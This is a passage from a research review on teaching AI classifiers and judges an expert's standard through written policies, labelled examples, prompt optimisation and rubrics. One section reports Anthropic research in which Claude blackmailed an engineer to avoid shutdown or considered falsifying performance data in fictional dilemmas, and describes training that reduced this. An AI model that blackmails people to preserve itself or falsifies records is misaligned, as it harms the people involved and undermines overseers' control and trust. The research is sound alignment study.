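|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The figures in the first column understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. If mistakes were independent, 46.3% would mean that the model was right about 93% of the time on each policy if each item came with ten policies, or about 86% if it came with five. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies each item came with.

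OpenAI made the safeguard models by further training the two gpt-oss models at the bottom. The gpt-oss models were given the same policies but scored 12 to 14 points lower, so a model that already has the policy can still learn to apply it better. The safeguard models' lead over gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, is small and reverses on ToxicChat, where the policy was only a short handwritten prompt.

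OpenAI also states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth training for more complex risks. But all six models in the table read the policy, and the report gives no score for a classifier trained on labels, so it doesn't show how large the advantage is or where it appears.

### Tests that include trained classifiers

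Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, made the missing comparison on four narrow tasks. The tasks were to check whether a customer service agent responded correctly to a user who repeats the same message, whether it kept employees' locations private, whether a research plan followed its instructions, and whether answers about health complied with regulations. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on each task, which had between 112 and 200 items.

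| Model | Repetition | Privacy | Plans | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89 | 77 | 87 | 75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 94 | 87 | 92 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, untrained | 52 | 70 | 52 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained for the task | 96 | 87 | 93 | 89 |

The trained model beat gpt-oss-safeguard on every task, by 6 to 14 points. Its lead over GPT-5-mini was no more than two points, except on health. Mazza and Levi work for Plurai, a company with an interest in the result.

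A model invented borderline cases from the written policy, and a case went into the training set only if a panel of other models agreed on the verdict. No expert labelled the data. The trained classifier therefore learned from the policy too, but through worked cases, which can settle questions that the policy's wording leaves open. For instance, the repetition rule applies when a user repeats or rephrases a message three times. The wording leaves unclear whether a gambler is rephrasing when he asks whether adding a bet raises the payout, and then whether it lowers it. The model that wrote the cases did not count this as rephrasing, and one of the judges on the panel disagreed. Training on such cases can make a classifier consistent, but it may still repeat the same errors by the expert's standard.

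Human labels also contain such conventions. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested Jev, a general model that returns a probability for each possible label, in place of each paper's own method on 46 test sets from published language research. Jev received the papers' label definitions but no labelled items. It matched or beat only 4 of the 38 methods that researchers had trained on the labels.

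Šuppa and Kopčan judged that the most common reason was an unstated convention. In one collection of hateful posts, annotators had used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150. An expert could write that convention down once someone noticed it, but the classifier learns it from the labels even if no one has.

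OpenAI's "tens of thousands" of labels may no longer be necessary. A 27-billion-parameter model that Šuppa and Kopčan trained on 500 labels closed a median of 97% of the gap between Jev and the papers' methods, while smaller, older kinds of classifier closed 59% with the same labels. At Meta, Liu and colleagues gave models the written policy and rewarded them for correct verdicts on a few hundred labelled examples. These models often matched or beat models trained to imitate tens of thousands of examples. Their training comes close to the "both" condition, and the results suggest that an expert with a written policy may need far fewer labels than the traditional method requires.

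### When the policy changes

A trained classifier should be weakest just after a policy change. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, tested this on 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Moderators had sorted the posts into four levels of risk for stirring up hostility between men and women. The researchers then changed the correct label for a fifth of the posts by introducing four exemptions, such as one for posts that only express sadness about a lost relationship.

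Under the original policy, a model trained on 40,000 of the posts had an average recall of 76.6% across the four levels, compared with about 50% for the same base model given only a written policy. After the policy changed, the trained model's recall fell to 65.6%, roughly what one would expect if it ignored the exemptions. A model that ignored them would still classify about 77% of the unaffected posts correctly, or 61% of the total, plus some of the changed ones by chance. Recall for the model given only a written policy also fell, to about 46%, still well below the trained model's.

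This doesn't mean that an outdated classifier is generally better than an up-to-date policy, because the paper describes the exemptions as used only to construct the test, so the policy reader may never have seen them. Lu and colleagues' own method, which takes a vote among past decisions, kept an average recall of 82.8%, but it used revised labels for the affected cases. With a fifth of the labels changed, that would be about 8,000 of the 40,000 stored posts. The researchers didn't try retraining the classifier on the same labels.

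Safety models that are given a written policy do better than trained classifiers when the content is unlike anything in the classifiers' training data. *SafePro* (2026) tested two safety models on harmful instructions to AI agents that do professional work. The model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, given a policy written for the purpose, detected 50.5% of the instructions, while Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed built-in policy, detected 10.9%.

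Training a safety model on one set of categories may make it worse at following another. On 1,000 random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard, a fixed-policy classifier, reached an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, the general model it derives from, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Scout is larger, which may explain part of the gap, and all these figures are rough because only 27 of the posts were unsafe.

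The same study compared the full written policy with examples in the prompt. Gemini 3.5, the best model, scored 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with ten typical past decisions for each type of violation plus ten safe posts. Using the examples cost 2.7 times as much as using the policy. Majumdar and colleagues didn't test the policy and the examples together.

Developers can also use labelled data to train a model to read policies. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) labelled the same posts under many contradictory policies. For hate speech, one policy might ban subtle slights against a long list of groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. A model trained on this data can't rely on a single idea of hate speech, so it has to use the policy to get the labels right.

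The resulting nine-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 91% on hate speech, using posts and policies it had not seen in training. GPT-4o scored 87%, and two fixed-policy classifiers scored 74% and 80%. But on a public hate speech test, all four scored between 82% and 84%. A fixed-policy classifier loses little accuracy when its policy resembles the one being applied. The method also needs policies clear enough for independent readers to agree on nearly every verdict, which rules out many of the standards that experts find hardest to put into words.

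Good results on the developers' own policies may not carry over to a real platform. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small classifier that takes written criteria and was trained on 54.1 million samples. It reached an F1 of 0.913 in its developers' test. Majumdar and colleagues tested it with Bluesky's policy and found that it caught 96% of the unsafe posts in the random sample but flagged a third of all posts, so its F1 was only 0.13.

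Someone choosing a safety model that takes a written policy can test directly whether it uses the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) pairs one image with two policies that require opposite verdicts, and gives credit only when the model gets both right. A model that ignores the policy would give the same verdict under both, so it would get half the single verdicts right but score zero on the pairs.

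### Demonstrations with and without reasons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested using examples that explain the standard themselves, as an alternative to bare labels and written policies. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 did something seriously wrong 22% of the time.

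The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. This cut the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged openness, honesty or respect for rules, and removed those instructions before training. The AI in these transcripts also resisted the temptation, but it was more likely to discuss its values. Training on the best set cut the rate to about 3%.

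In one transcript made without the extra instructions, an AI that assesses damaged ships summarises its tasks and notes that staff have suggested sabotaging a rival system. It doesn't sabotage the system, but a model trained on this transcript could learn merely to get on with its work. In a transcript that includes reasoning, an AI considers altering performance data, recognises that this would falsify records, and decides to object openly to the unfair measure instead. The reasoning rules out some of the wrong lessons a model could draw, as does the lecturer's example of a long answer that cites no source and gets a low mark.

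In the most efficient training set, users described their own ethical dilemmas and Claude gave them careful advice. The AI itself faced no temptations. Three million tokens of this advice data (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well on the three scenarios as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

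To produce the training set, Claude rewrote each response with access to the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have. Training on ethical advice without this rewriting left the misconduct rate at 19%, close to where it started. The rewriting may have improved the responses in several ways, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of better advice.

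Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. In one experiment, the two together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Their overall impression is that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone and that doing both appears to work best.

This evidence bears only indirectly on how an expert can pass on a grading standard. It concerns how an assistant behaves, not how it judges other people's work, and a model can behave well without being able to tell a 5 from a 6. The most striking results also compare examples with and without reasons, and those reasons were part of the demonstrations, not a separate list of rules. The closest equivalent in grading is NAEP's annotated training papers.

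## Prompt optimisation: turning labelled data into instructions or examples

If the geography lecturer has marked 50 answers and has no time to mark more, the lecturer could show some of them to the judge as examples, or use all 50 to test the rubric, rewording it until the judge's marks are close to the lecturer's own. Prompt optimisers are programs that automate this trial and error by running many versions of a prompt on labelled items and keeping the version that scores best. An optimiser can use the same labels and the same number of trials to improve either instructions or examples. This makes the comparison fairer than most, because neither method gets more of the expert's time.

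### How the two searches work

The prompt again has the form that Wan and colleagues use, P(x) = [I, e₁, …, eₖ, x]. The optimiser has a validation set of n items, each an input xᵢ with its correct answer yᵢ, and looks for the prompt

P* = argmax over P of (1/n) Σ g(f(P(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

where f(P(xᵢ)) is the model's response and g scores it, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An instruction search changes the instruction I, and an example search changes the examples e₁ to eₖ. The researchers then measure the winning prompt on test items that the optimiser never saw.

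ProTeGi, one of the instruction optimisers in the comparison, starts with the instruction "Let's think step by step" and runs it on the validation set. It passes the mistakes to a stronger model, which criticises the instruction, rewrites it to address those criticisms and also paraphrases it. ProTeGi keeps the most promising versions and repeats the process. For the lecturer, a search like this might change "an adequate explanation" to "an explanation that names something able to stay in the air for a year".

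The simplest example search is random. It starts with the validation items that the model already gets right and the model's reasoning for each. It draws 32 random sets of three, tries each set in the prompt and keeps the best.

### In 2024, examples won

Wan and colleagues ran these searches on more than 20 tasks, mostly from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language problems. The table shows three Google models' average accuracy on the test items.

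| Prompt | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting instruction, no examples | 60.3% | 63.1% | 75.1% |
| ProTeGi instruction, no examples | 68.1% | 65.9% | 80.4% |
| ProTeGi instruction, random examples | 70.8% | 72.7% | 82.4% |
| Starting instruction, examples from random search | 71.2% | 75.8% | 83.3% |
| ProTeGi instruction, examples from random search | 75.9% | 78.3% | 84.5% |

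Random search for examples, with a one-line instruction, beat the best instruction optimiser on all three models. For PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the lead is less than one point once the optimised instruction has any examples beside it. Doing both searches worked best. This used twice as many trials, but when the researchers split 32 trials between the two searches, every split they tried still beat using all 32 on one.

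The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 80.4% when its prompt included every correct answer from the validation set, and higher when it included only three well-chosen ones.

Some of the optimised instructions also contained examples. ProTeGi's best instruction for a task on adjective order had a list of rules and a garbled mnemonic, followed by four validation questions that the stronger model had copied in, one still with the wrong answer the model had given. The full instruction scored 84.5%, the copied questions alone 80.5%, and the rest of the instruction alone 71.0%. Wan and colleagues found such examples surprisingly often in high-scoring instructions, so part of the instruction searches' success came from examples.

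These examples mostly taught the model how to approach a task. On puzzles about who is telling the truth, accuracy rose from 55% to 97% once the model had an example that went through the speakers one at a time. On a sarcasm task, the best examples gave only the answer, without reasoning. A judge who has to learn how much an expert deducts for a missing source needs examples that show the size of the deduction rather than a way of working.

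Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, found much the same with a small Llama model on seven tasks. They introduced MIPRO, an optimiser that searches for instructions and examples together. Optimised examples alone beat optimised instructions alone on six tasks. The exception was a quiz whose answers had to take different forms for people, dates and places. The starting instruction stated these rules, and a few examples could not cover them all. Accuracy on the quiz was 6.0% with the starting prompt, 10.4% with optimised examples, 14.6% with optimised instructions and 23.3% with both.

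Their heart disease task is closer to judging, because the model had to sort patients into two groups and the starting instruction gave no criteria. The model scored 25.8% with optimised instructions and 79.2% with optimised examples. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues suggest that instruction optimisers are poor at inferring unwritten criteria. But random guessing would score about 50%, so the model without examples must have been swapping the two groups or giving unusable answers, and the examples may have corrected that as well.

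### GEPA reverses the ranking

A year later, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) got better results from instructions alone with their optimiser, GEPA. It runs the current prompt on three training items and collects the model's reasoning, the scores and written feedback on what went wrong. A model uses these to rewrite the instruction. If the new version does better on the same three items, GEPA tests it on the whole validation set. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts that each do best on at least one validation item, and picks the next prompt to revise from that pool.

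The table shows GPT-4.1 mini's average gain over the starting prompt on six benchmarks, which cover question answering, fact-checking, privacy, following precise instructions and mathematics. MIPROv2 is a later version of MIPRO, and TextGrad and Trace are rival optimisers that also learn from written feedback.

| Optimiser | What it changes | Written feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Instructions | Yes | 3.27 |
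| MIPROv2 without examples | Instructions | No | 4.11 |
| MIPROv2 | Instructions and examples | No | 5.64 |
| TextGrad | Instructions | Yes | 6.11 |
| GEPA | Instructions | Yes | 12.19 |
| GEPA with merging | Instructions | Yes | 13.33 |

Merging combines parts of two successful prompts. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to newer models, which are better at following instructions and reflecting on their own mistakes, and also to GEPA's design.

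Their figures give some support to the first explanation. MIPROv2's examples helped GPT-4.1 mini on average only because of one benchmark, HotpotQA, where they raised the score from 38 to 58. On the other five, MIPROv2 did about two points better without examples. But the same model gained only 4.11 points from MIPROv2's instructions, so its ability can't explain the further eight points it gained from GEPA's instructions.

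Richer feedback alone doesn't explain them either, since TextGrad and Trace received nearly the same feedback and gained half as much or less. The pool seems to have made a large difference. In a test on four of the benchmarks with a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained 12.4 points with its pool and 6.1 when it always revised the top-scoring prompt. The exact rule for choosing from the pool may not matter much. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, choose prompts to revise at random from all those that improved on a few training questions, and one version or another of their method came out ahead in seven of ten comparisons that included GEPA.

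The comparison with MIPROv2 was also less even than it looks, because GEPA received more information. On HotpotQA, GEPA's feedback listed the documents that the system still had to find, while MIPROv2 worked from scores. An expert takes longer to write a comment beside every mark than to write the mark alone, and those comments could equally well go into examples, as they do in NAEP's annotated training papers. Software produced the feedback on these benchmarks without taking up an expert's time, but it can't do that for an essay.

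Agrawal and colleagues say that GEPA's prompts consist mostly of general rules, unlike the instructions with copied questions that Wan and colleagues found. The HotpotQA prompt they print is mostly rules, but it also includes a suggested search for "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". GEPA instructs the model to include niche facts about the task in the prompts it writes, so those prompts probably retain some details that apply only to the items they were learned from.

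GEPA does not lead consistently in later results. *PrefPO* (2026) compared methods on nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks, and its own method came first on four, MIPROv2 on three and GEPA on two. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found that GEPA raised two models' scores on a set of maths problems by 5.6 and 7.6 points but did not raise their scores on HotpotQA, where GPT-4.1 mini had gained 31 points.

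### Do stronger models need examples less?

Examples often help models on ordinary tasks. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), which tests models on text classification, four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's scores by 1% to 3% and often improved those of the much smaller Qwen3-8B by more than 10%. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples no longer help strong models reason about maths problems, and mainly show them how to format the answer.

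This trend arises partly because strong models have fewer errors to correct. In Wan and colleagues' results, random search for examples added 12.6 points for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 8.2 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but it removed about a third of the errors in both cases.

There is also less reason to expect the trend in judging, because even a strong model can't predict that this lecturer gives the ash explanation 1 mark out of 4. GPT-5.2's results in *TextReasoningBench* are consistent with this. Its gains were larger on the more subjective tasks, at nearly 4% each for emotion and sarcasm, although the differences are small.

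### Overfitting to examples and to instructions

An optimiser picks the prompt that scores best on its own labelled items, and some of that score comes from luck or from features specific to those items. Wan and colleagues measured this effect as the gap between validation and test accuracy, which was smaller for optimised examples than for optimised instructions on every combination of model and tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with few validation items, instruction search raised validation accuracy at least as much as example search did, but the gain did not carry over to the test set. Agrawal and colleagues repeated the comparison and found a smaller gap for GEPA's instructions than for optimised examples.

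Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' scores suggest that neither instructions nor examples are always worse. For each of four tasks, the next table shows how many points the method that did best in training gained, both in training and on the test.

| Task | Examples: training / test | Instructions: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles with negation | 18.4 / 8.3 | 13.0 / 7.0 |
| HotpotQA | 13.8 / 10.1 | 6.5 / 2.9 |
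| Finding evidence for claims | 14.4 / 12.3 | 7.5 / 7.8 |
| HotpotQA with rules about the form of the answer | 2.6 / 4.4 | 8.8 / 8.6 |

With either form, about half the gain on the logic puzzles disappeared on the test puzzles, which were easier to begin with and so left less room to improve. The gains on the quiz with rules carried over in full.

*TextReg* (2026) describes overfitted prompts that grow longer as they collect narrow rules, each suited to a few training items. Such a prompt can still do well on new items of the same kind but fail on harder or slightly different ones. An instruction can also end up containing the answers themselves. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), accuracy was 95.3% when the optimiser received the test items as feedback and 73.4% when it did not.

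With little data, the search can produce a worse prompt than the one it started with. In *MAGE* (2026), where the optimisers had 30 training items, GEPA's prompt scored 34.0% on the test, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt. GEPA normally keeps the starting prompt as a candidate, so the worse prompt presumably scored higher on the few items used to choose between them. A lecturer with 50 marked answers should keep some of them out of the search to test the new prompt, and return to the original rubric if it scores higher.

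Optimised prompts can also overfit to one model. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a prompt that GEPA had optimised for DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than handwritten ones on Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B transferred well to GPT-4.1 mini, with a gain of 9 points.

### Stress and emotion

Almost all the tasks so far have a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's standard. *Identifying Effective Strategies in Prompt Evolution for Stress and Emotion Prediction* (Yi, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on tasks closer to judging. Models decided whether the writer of a Reddit passage was under stress, and which of 28 labels fitted a Reddit comment, with human annotators' labels as the correct answers. The methods were the starting prompt, up to eight unselected examples, TextGrad, MIPROv2, GEPA and GEPA with merging. Each search had 100 training and 100 validation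 items. The table shows which method did best on the 200 test items, averaged over five runs. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the separate labels, so rare emotions count as much as common ones.

| Task and model | Best accuracy | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stress, Qwen3-8B | GEPA, 63.5% | GEPA, 67.8% |
| Stress, Qwen3-32B | Unselected examples, 68.5% | GEPA with merging, 71.8% |
| Emotions, Qwen3-8B | MIPROv2, 23.7% | MIPROv2, 16.8% |
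| Emotions, Qwen3-32B | GEPA, 26.0% | GEPA with merging, 25.1% |

GEPA's two versions lead in five of the eight cases, and methods that use examples lead in the other three. With 200 test items, leads of a few points could easily be due to chance.

The instructions are more informative than the scores because they approximate the annotators' standard in words. One revision added some signs of distress and a rule that stress depends on the writer's current emotional state, not on past events. An expert could read that rule and agree or disagree with it. With this revision, the validation score rose from 66.6% to 79.8%.

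Other rules were wrong. One prompt told the model to choose a single main emotion, although the task allowed several. Another numbered the 28 emotions but matched only three to the correct number, which cut the score from 31.6% to 17.8%. GEPA's quick check on three items also let poor revisions through. In one search, it accepted a prompt that got one item right when the previous prompt had got none, but on the full validation set the new prompt scored 19% and the old one 20%. Of three prompts selected for the stress task, the one with the highest validation score did worst on the test. Yi and colleagues recommend that clinicians check such prompts before anyone relies on them, which is at least possible with written rules.

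### Optimised prompts for judges

Few studies optimise a judge's prompt and then compare the judge's scores with human scores. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), adding labelled examples raised a judge's agreement with people from 0.80 to 0.86, but the test had only ten items. Optimising instructions has had mixed results. According to *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), Darshan and Divekar optimised judge instructions for several criteria at once and failed to improve on the original prompt in six of ten set-ups. They attribute the failures to feedback that was spread too thinly and instructions that interfered with one another.

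The most useful comparison is by Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*. Their judges scored conversations between shoppers and chatbots from 1 to 5 on qualities such as toxicity and bias. An optimiser revised the judge's prompt six times over a run of 500 items, using the human scores for items the judge had already seen. To test the prompts' robustness, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores after item 214. The table shows the judges' median error in runs where low scores came first.

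| Judge and what the optimiser changed | Before the change | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, rubric | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, examples | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, instructions (GEPA), then examples | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 4, rubric | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4, examples | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 4, rules and examples together | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

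Rewritten rubrics fitted the early conversations much better than chosen examples did. Just before the change, GPT-5.4-nano's error with the new rubric was less than half its error with the original prompt. Just after the change, its error with the new rubric was 8% higher than with the original prompt. The change didn't hurt the judges given examples. Prompts with both a rewritten rubric and examples were the best overall for each judge across all the types of run, although the best combination differed between the two judges.

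Kleinkop and colleagues think the rubrics may have become too specialised, but don't claim to have shown it. A rubric written from mostly low-scoring conversations may have taught the judge to expect low scores, which would lower its error only while scores stayed low. The researchers report errors but not rankings, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

It helped to revise the prompt as soon as errors began to rise. With the rubric method and GPT-5.4-nano, this cut the error over the whole run from 0.53 to 0.47, though it required more frequent revisions. It also required an immediate human score for every item, and an expert who could supply those scores would not need a judge.

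MemAlign, a method in the MLflow toolkit for building AI systems, uses both written criteria and examples. It turns the expert's feedback into general guidelines, which the judge always sees, and stores the cases the judge got wrong as examples, which it retrieves when a similar item comes up.

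## Research reports and expert tasks: rubrics that contain or come with examples

MemAlign stores its guidelines and examples separately, so the judge has to work out which example relates to which guideline. An expert can link them more closely by putting examples inside a criterion, attaching graded answers to it, or writing the criteria from examples.

### Examples inside a criterion

Deep research systems are AI models that search the web and write long reports. To test them, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, had experts write 2,593 criteria for 101 report requests. Reports from Google's system averaged about 7,500 words. The project took more than 2,800 hours, or over an hour per criterion. Some criteria include a short list of things that would satisfy them, in the form "(e.g., …)".

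To test whether these lists helped, the researchers had a model delete them without changing the other wording. They also had a model expand each criterion into one sentence of about 100 words, with definitions, limits and more examples. They then compared a judge's verdicts with those of nine experts. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Marking scale and author of the reports | Examples deleted | Experts' wording | Expanded by a model |
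|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Yes or no, Google | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| Yes or no, OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |
| Three levels, Perplexity | 0.523 | 0.559 | 0.371 |
| Three levels, Google | 0.539 | 0.567 | 0.417 |
| Three levels, OpenAI | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.387 |

Sharma and colleagues put the benefit of the examples at 3 to 4 points for yes-or-no marking and 2 to 3 points for three levels, but their table shows 1.2 to 2.8 points and 2.5 to 3.6 points, respectively. Either way, the gain is small but appears in all six rows of the table. The model's expansions caused a much larger drop, of 15 to 22 points.

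The paper doesn't show any criterion in both versions, so the following example is invented. Suppose a town asks for a report on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones.

| Version | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Examples deleted | The report names a running cost that would fall. |
| Expert's wording | The report names a running cost that would fall (e.g., diesel, oil changes, brake repairs). |
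| Expanded by a model | The report names a running cost that would fall, such as diesel, oil changes or brake repairs, estimates the yearly saving per bus from a recent and credible source, and explains how the saving depends on route length, electricity prices and winter temperatures. |

One report mentions that the town would no longer have to buy diesel. This meets the expert's criterion but covers only the first of the three things the expanded version requires. Under the judge's instructions, the expanded version is "partially satisfied", which counts as a failure in yes-or-no marking.

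The expansion prompt made this kind of change likely because it included instructions to keep the criterion's meaning but also to add facts that reports should cover and "any information that may be missing". Sharma and colleagues suggest that the expansions drifted from the experts' meaning and shifted the emphasis. They don't report whether the extra errors were mostly wrongful failures, as this explanation would predict.

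The expanded criteria also contained plenty of examples, so including examples isn't enough to help. The experts' lists recorded what the experts had in mind, while the model had to guess. The experts also presumably gave their verdicts using the original wording, so any rewriting, good or bad, would make the judge's instructions differ from theirs. Deleting the examples sometimes removed part of the requirement too. For instance, the model was told to delete a list of the data sources that would count, and without it the judge couldn't know which ones the expert would accept.

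None of these examples includes an expert's verdict. "Diesel, oil changes, brake repairs" is part of a reference answer, and it can't show the judge whether a vague phrase such as "lower maintenance" is good enough. To learn that, the judge needs to see a report and the expert's verdict on it.

### A marked answer beside the rubric

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built a judge that is given exactly this. For *Xpertbench*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,346 tasks from professionals in fields such as finance, law and medicine. Each task has a rubric, and the rubrics average about 17 weighted points. One task is to compare the finances of two American defence companies for a credit rating committee.

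Their method, ShotJudge, starts with GPT-5's answer to a task. Experts who don't know which model wrote the answer decide whether it meets each point in the rubric and explain why, and senior experts check their work. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the task, the rubric, the GPT-5 answer with all the experts' verdicts and reasons, and the new answer to mark. This prompt resembles a NAEP scorer's packet with a single annotated paper.

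Preparing marked answers takes a lot of expert time. The team did it for only 245 tasks, which at 17 points each comes to roughly 4,000 verdicts with reasons. They could reuse each marked answer for every model they tested, and they list scores for 14 models. A lecturer who sets one question to hundreds of students would get more use out of each marked answer than a company that needs a new one for every task.

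The reported reliability of 52.0% is the share of comparisons where the judge and the experts preferred the same answer minus the share where they preferred opposite ones. If there were no ties, the judge and the experts agreed on 76% and disagreed on 24%. *Xpertbench* states that this is significantly better than judging without a marked answer, but gives no figure for that condition, so the size of the gain is unknown.

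A single marked answer also shows the judge either a success or a failure on each point, but not both. GPT-5 scored 58.7% on these tasks with its reasoning set to high. If the marked answers were about as good, the judge saw a success on roughly three-fifths of the points and a failure on the rest.

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) gives figures for rubrics with and without examples. Five models scored four kinds of text using human-written rubrics, first alone and then with some scored texts added. The table shows the rank correlation with human scores, averaged across the five models.

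| Texts | Rubric only | Rubric and scored texts |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| News summaries | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Biomedical summaries | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Replies in a conversation | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The correlation rose in 13 of the 20 pairings of model and text type, fell in six and stayed the same in one. Since rank correlation ignores how harshly a model scores overall, the examples seem to have conveyed a little about quality. They made almost no difference for conversations, where the models already ranked replies much as people did. On biomedical summaries, a few scored texts could not make up for the models' limited knowledge of the subject.

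### Graded answers for each criterion

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a free software package, has the judge decide one criterion at a time. Each prompt contains the criterion, a few past answers labelled "met" or "unmet" on it, and the new answer. The software balances the two labels because mostly positive examples can make a judge too lenient, as they did with Ahmad and colleagues' video judge.

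They tested it on 1,240 answers to four university chemistry questions, which teaching assistants had marked on 27 yes-or-no criteria. In 819 decisions about answers that were not used as examples, Gemini 3 Flash was right 78.0% of the time without examples and 80.7% with five examples per criterion. Adding the examples corrected 54 decisions and made 32 correct ones wrong.

The gain is probably real but small. Each student's answer accounts for several of the decisions, so the decisions aren't independent, and Rao and Callison-Burch don't claim statistical significance. In a separate run, accuracy was 77.2% with no examples, 79.0% with three, 80.0% with five, 79.7% with ten and 80.8% with twenty, so the first five examples gave most of the benefit. A much smaller model that other researchers had trained on about 1,000 of the marked answers reached 86.8%.

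Two of the 27 criteria explain much of the remaining gap. One question asks why it takes more energy to remove each successive electron from a silicon atom. The rubric has separate criteria for a full explanation of how this relates to potential energy, which earns two points, and a partial explanation, which earns one. In another run with five examples, the judge was right about the partial explanation for only 5 of 32 students. On another question, it was wrong about a similar partial-credit criterion for 17 of 31.

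Rao and Callison-Burch observe that the judge gave credit for partial explanations when the human marker did not, perhaps because of an unwritten convention. The highest score on the silicon question is 7.9, exactly the total for the other seven criteria, so the markers apparently gave credit for a full explanation or a partial one, never both. A judge that sees only "partially explains" will naturally decide that a full explanation meets that criterion too. Adding "and does not fully explain" to the criterion might have conveyed the convention, which the five labelled answers evidently did not.

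Those two criteria produced 44 of the judge's 156 errors in that run. Without those 44 errors, the judge would have been right on about 86% of decisions, nearly as many as the trained model. Better wording wouldn't fix all of them, so 86% is a best case. But the result suggests that the expert should check accuracy on each criterion before grading more examples, since a few minutes spent rewording one line may improve the judge more than another 15 labelled answers.

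On 80 chatbot conversations, removing the examples for each criterion lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 2.1 for a small Llama model. The researchers ran each test once, and a language model wrote the reference labels, so these results are weak evidence of how well examples convey an expert's standard.

### Criteria written from pairs of answers

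An expert short of time might let a model write the criteria, since models are good at naming the right qualities. Siro and colleagues found that when five models wrote rubrics from a task description alone, an average of 78% of their distinct criteria matched ones that people had written. Showing the models a good and a bad text for each task barely changed the average, which was 77%.

But models can reach different verdicts even when their criteria have the same names. When all five models scored conversations with a rubric that GPT-4o had written, their agreement (intraclass correlation) ranged from 0.40 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. On biomedical summaries, agreement was below 0.20 for every criterion in GPT-4o's rubric and zero for "terminology use". The models had also ranked these summaries badly with human criteria, so the wording can't be the only problem. Still, a phrase such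 as "uses terminology accurately" gives little help to a judge who doesn't know which terms are accurate.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *RubricBench*, a harder test of model-written criteria. It has 1,147 pairs of responses, each to a single request, and the judge must pick the response people preferred. They looked for pairs with complex requests, hidden errors of reasoning, or a worse response that looks better because it is longer, more neatly formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the responses. For a walking tour for elderly visitors, for instance, a good rubric would include rest breaks, though the request doesn't mention them.

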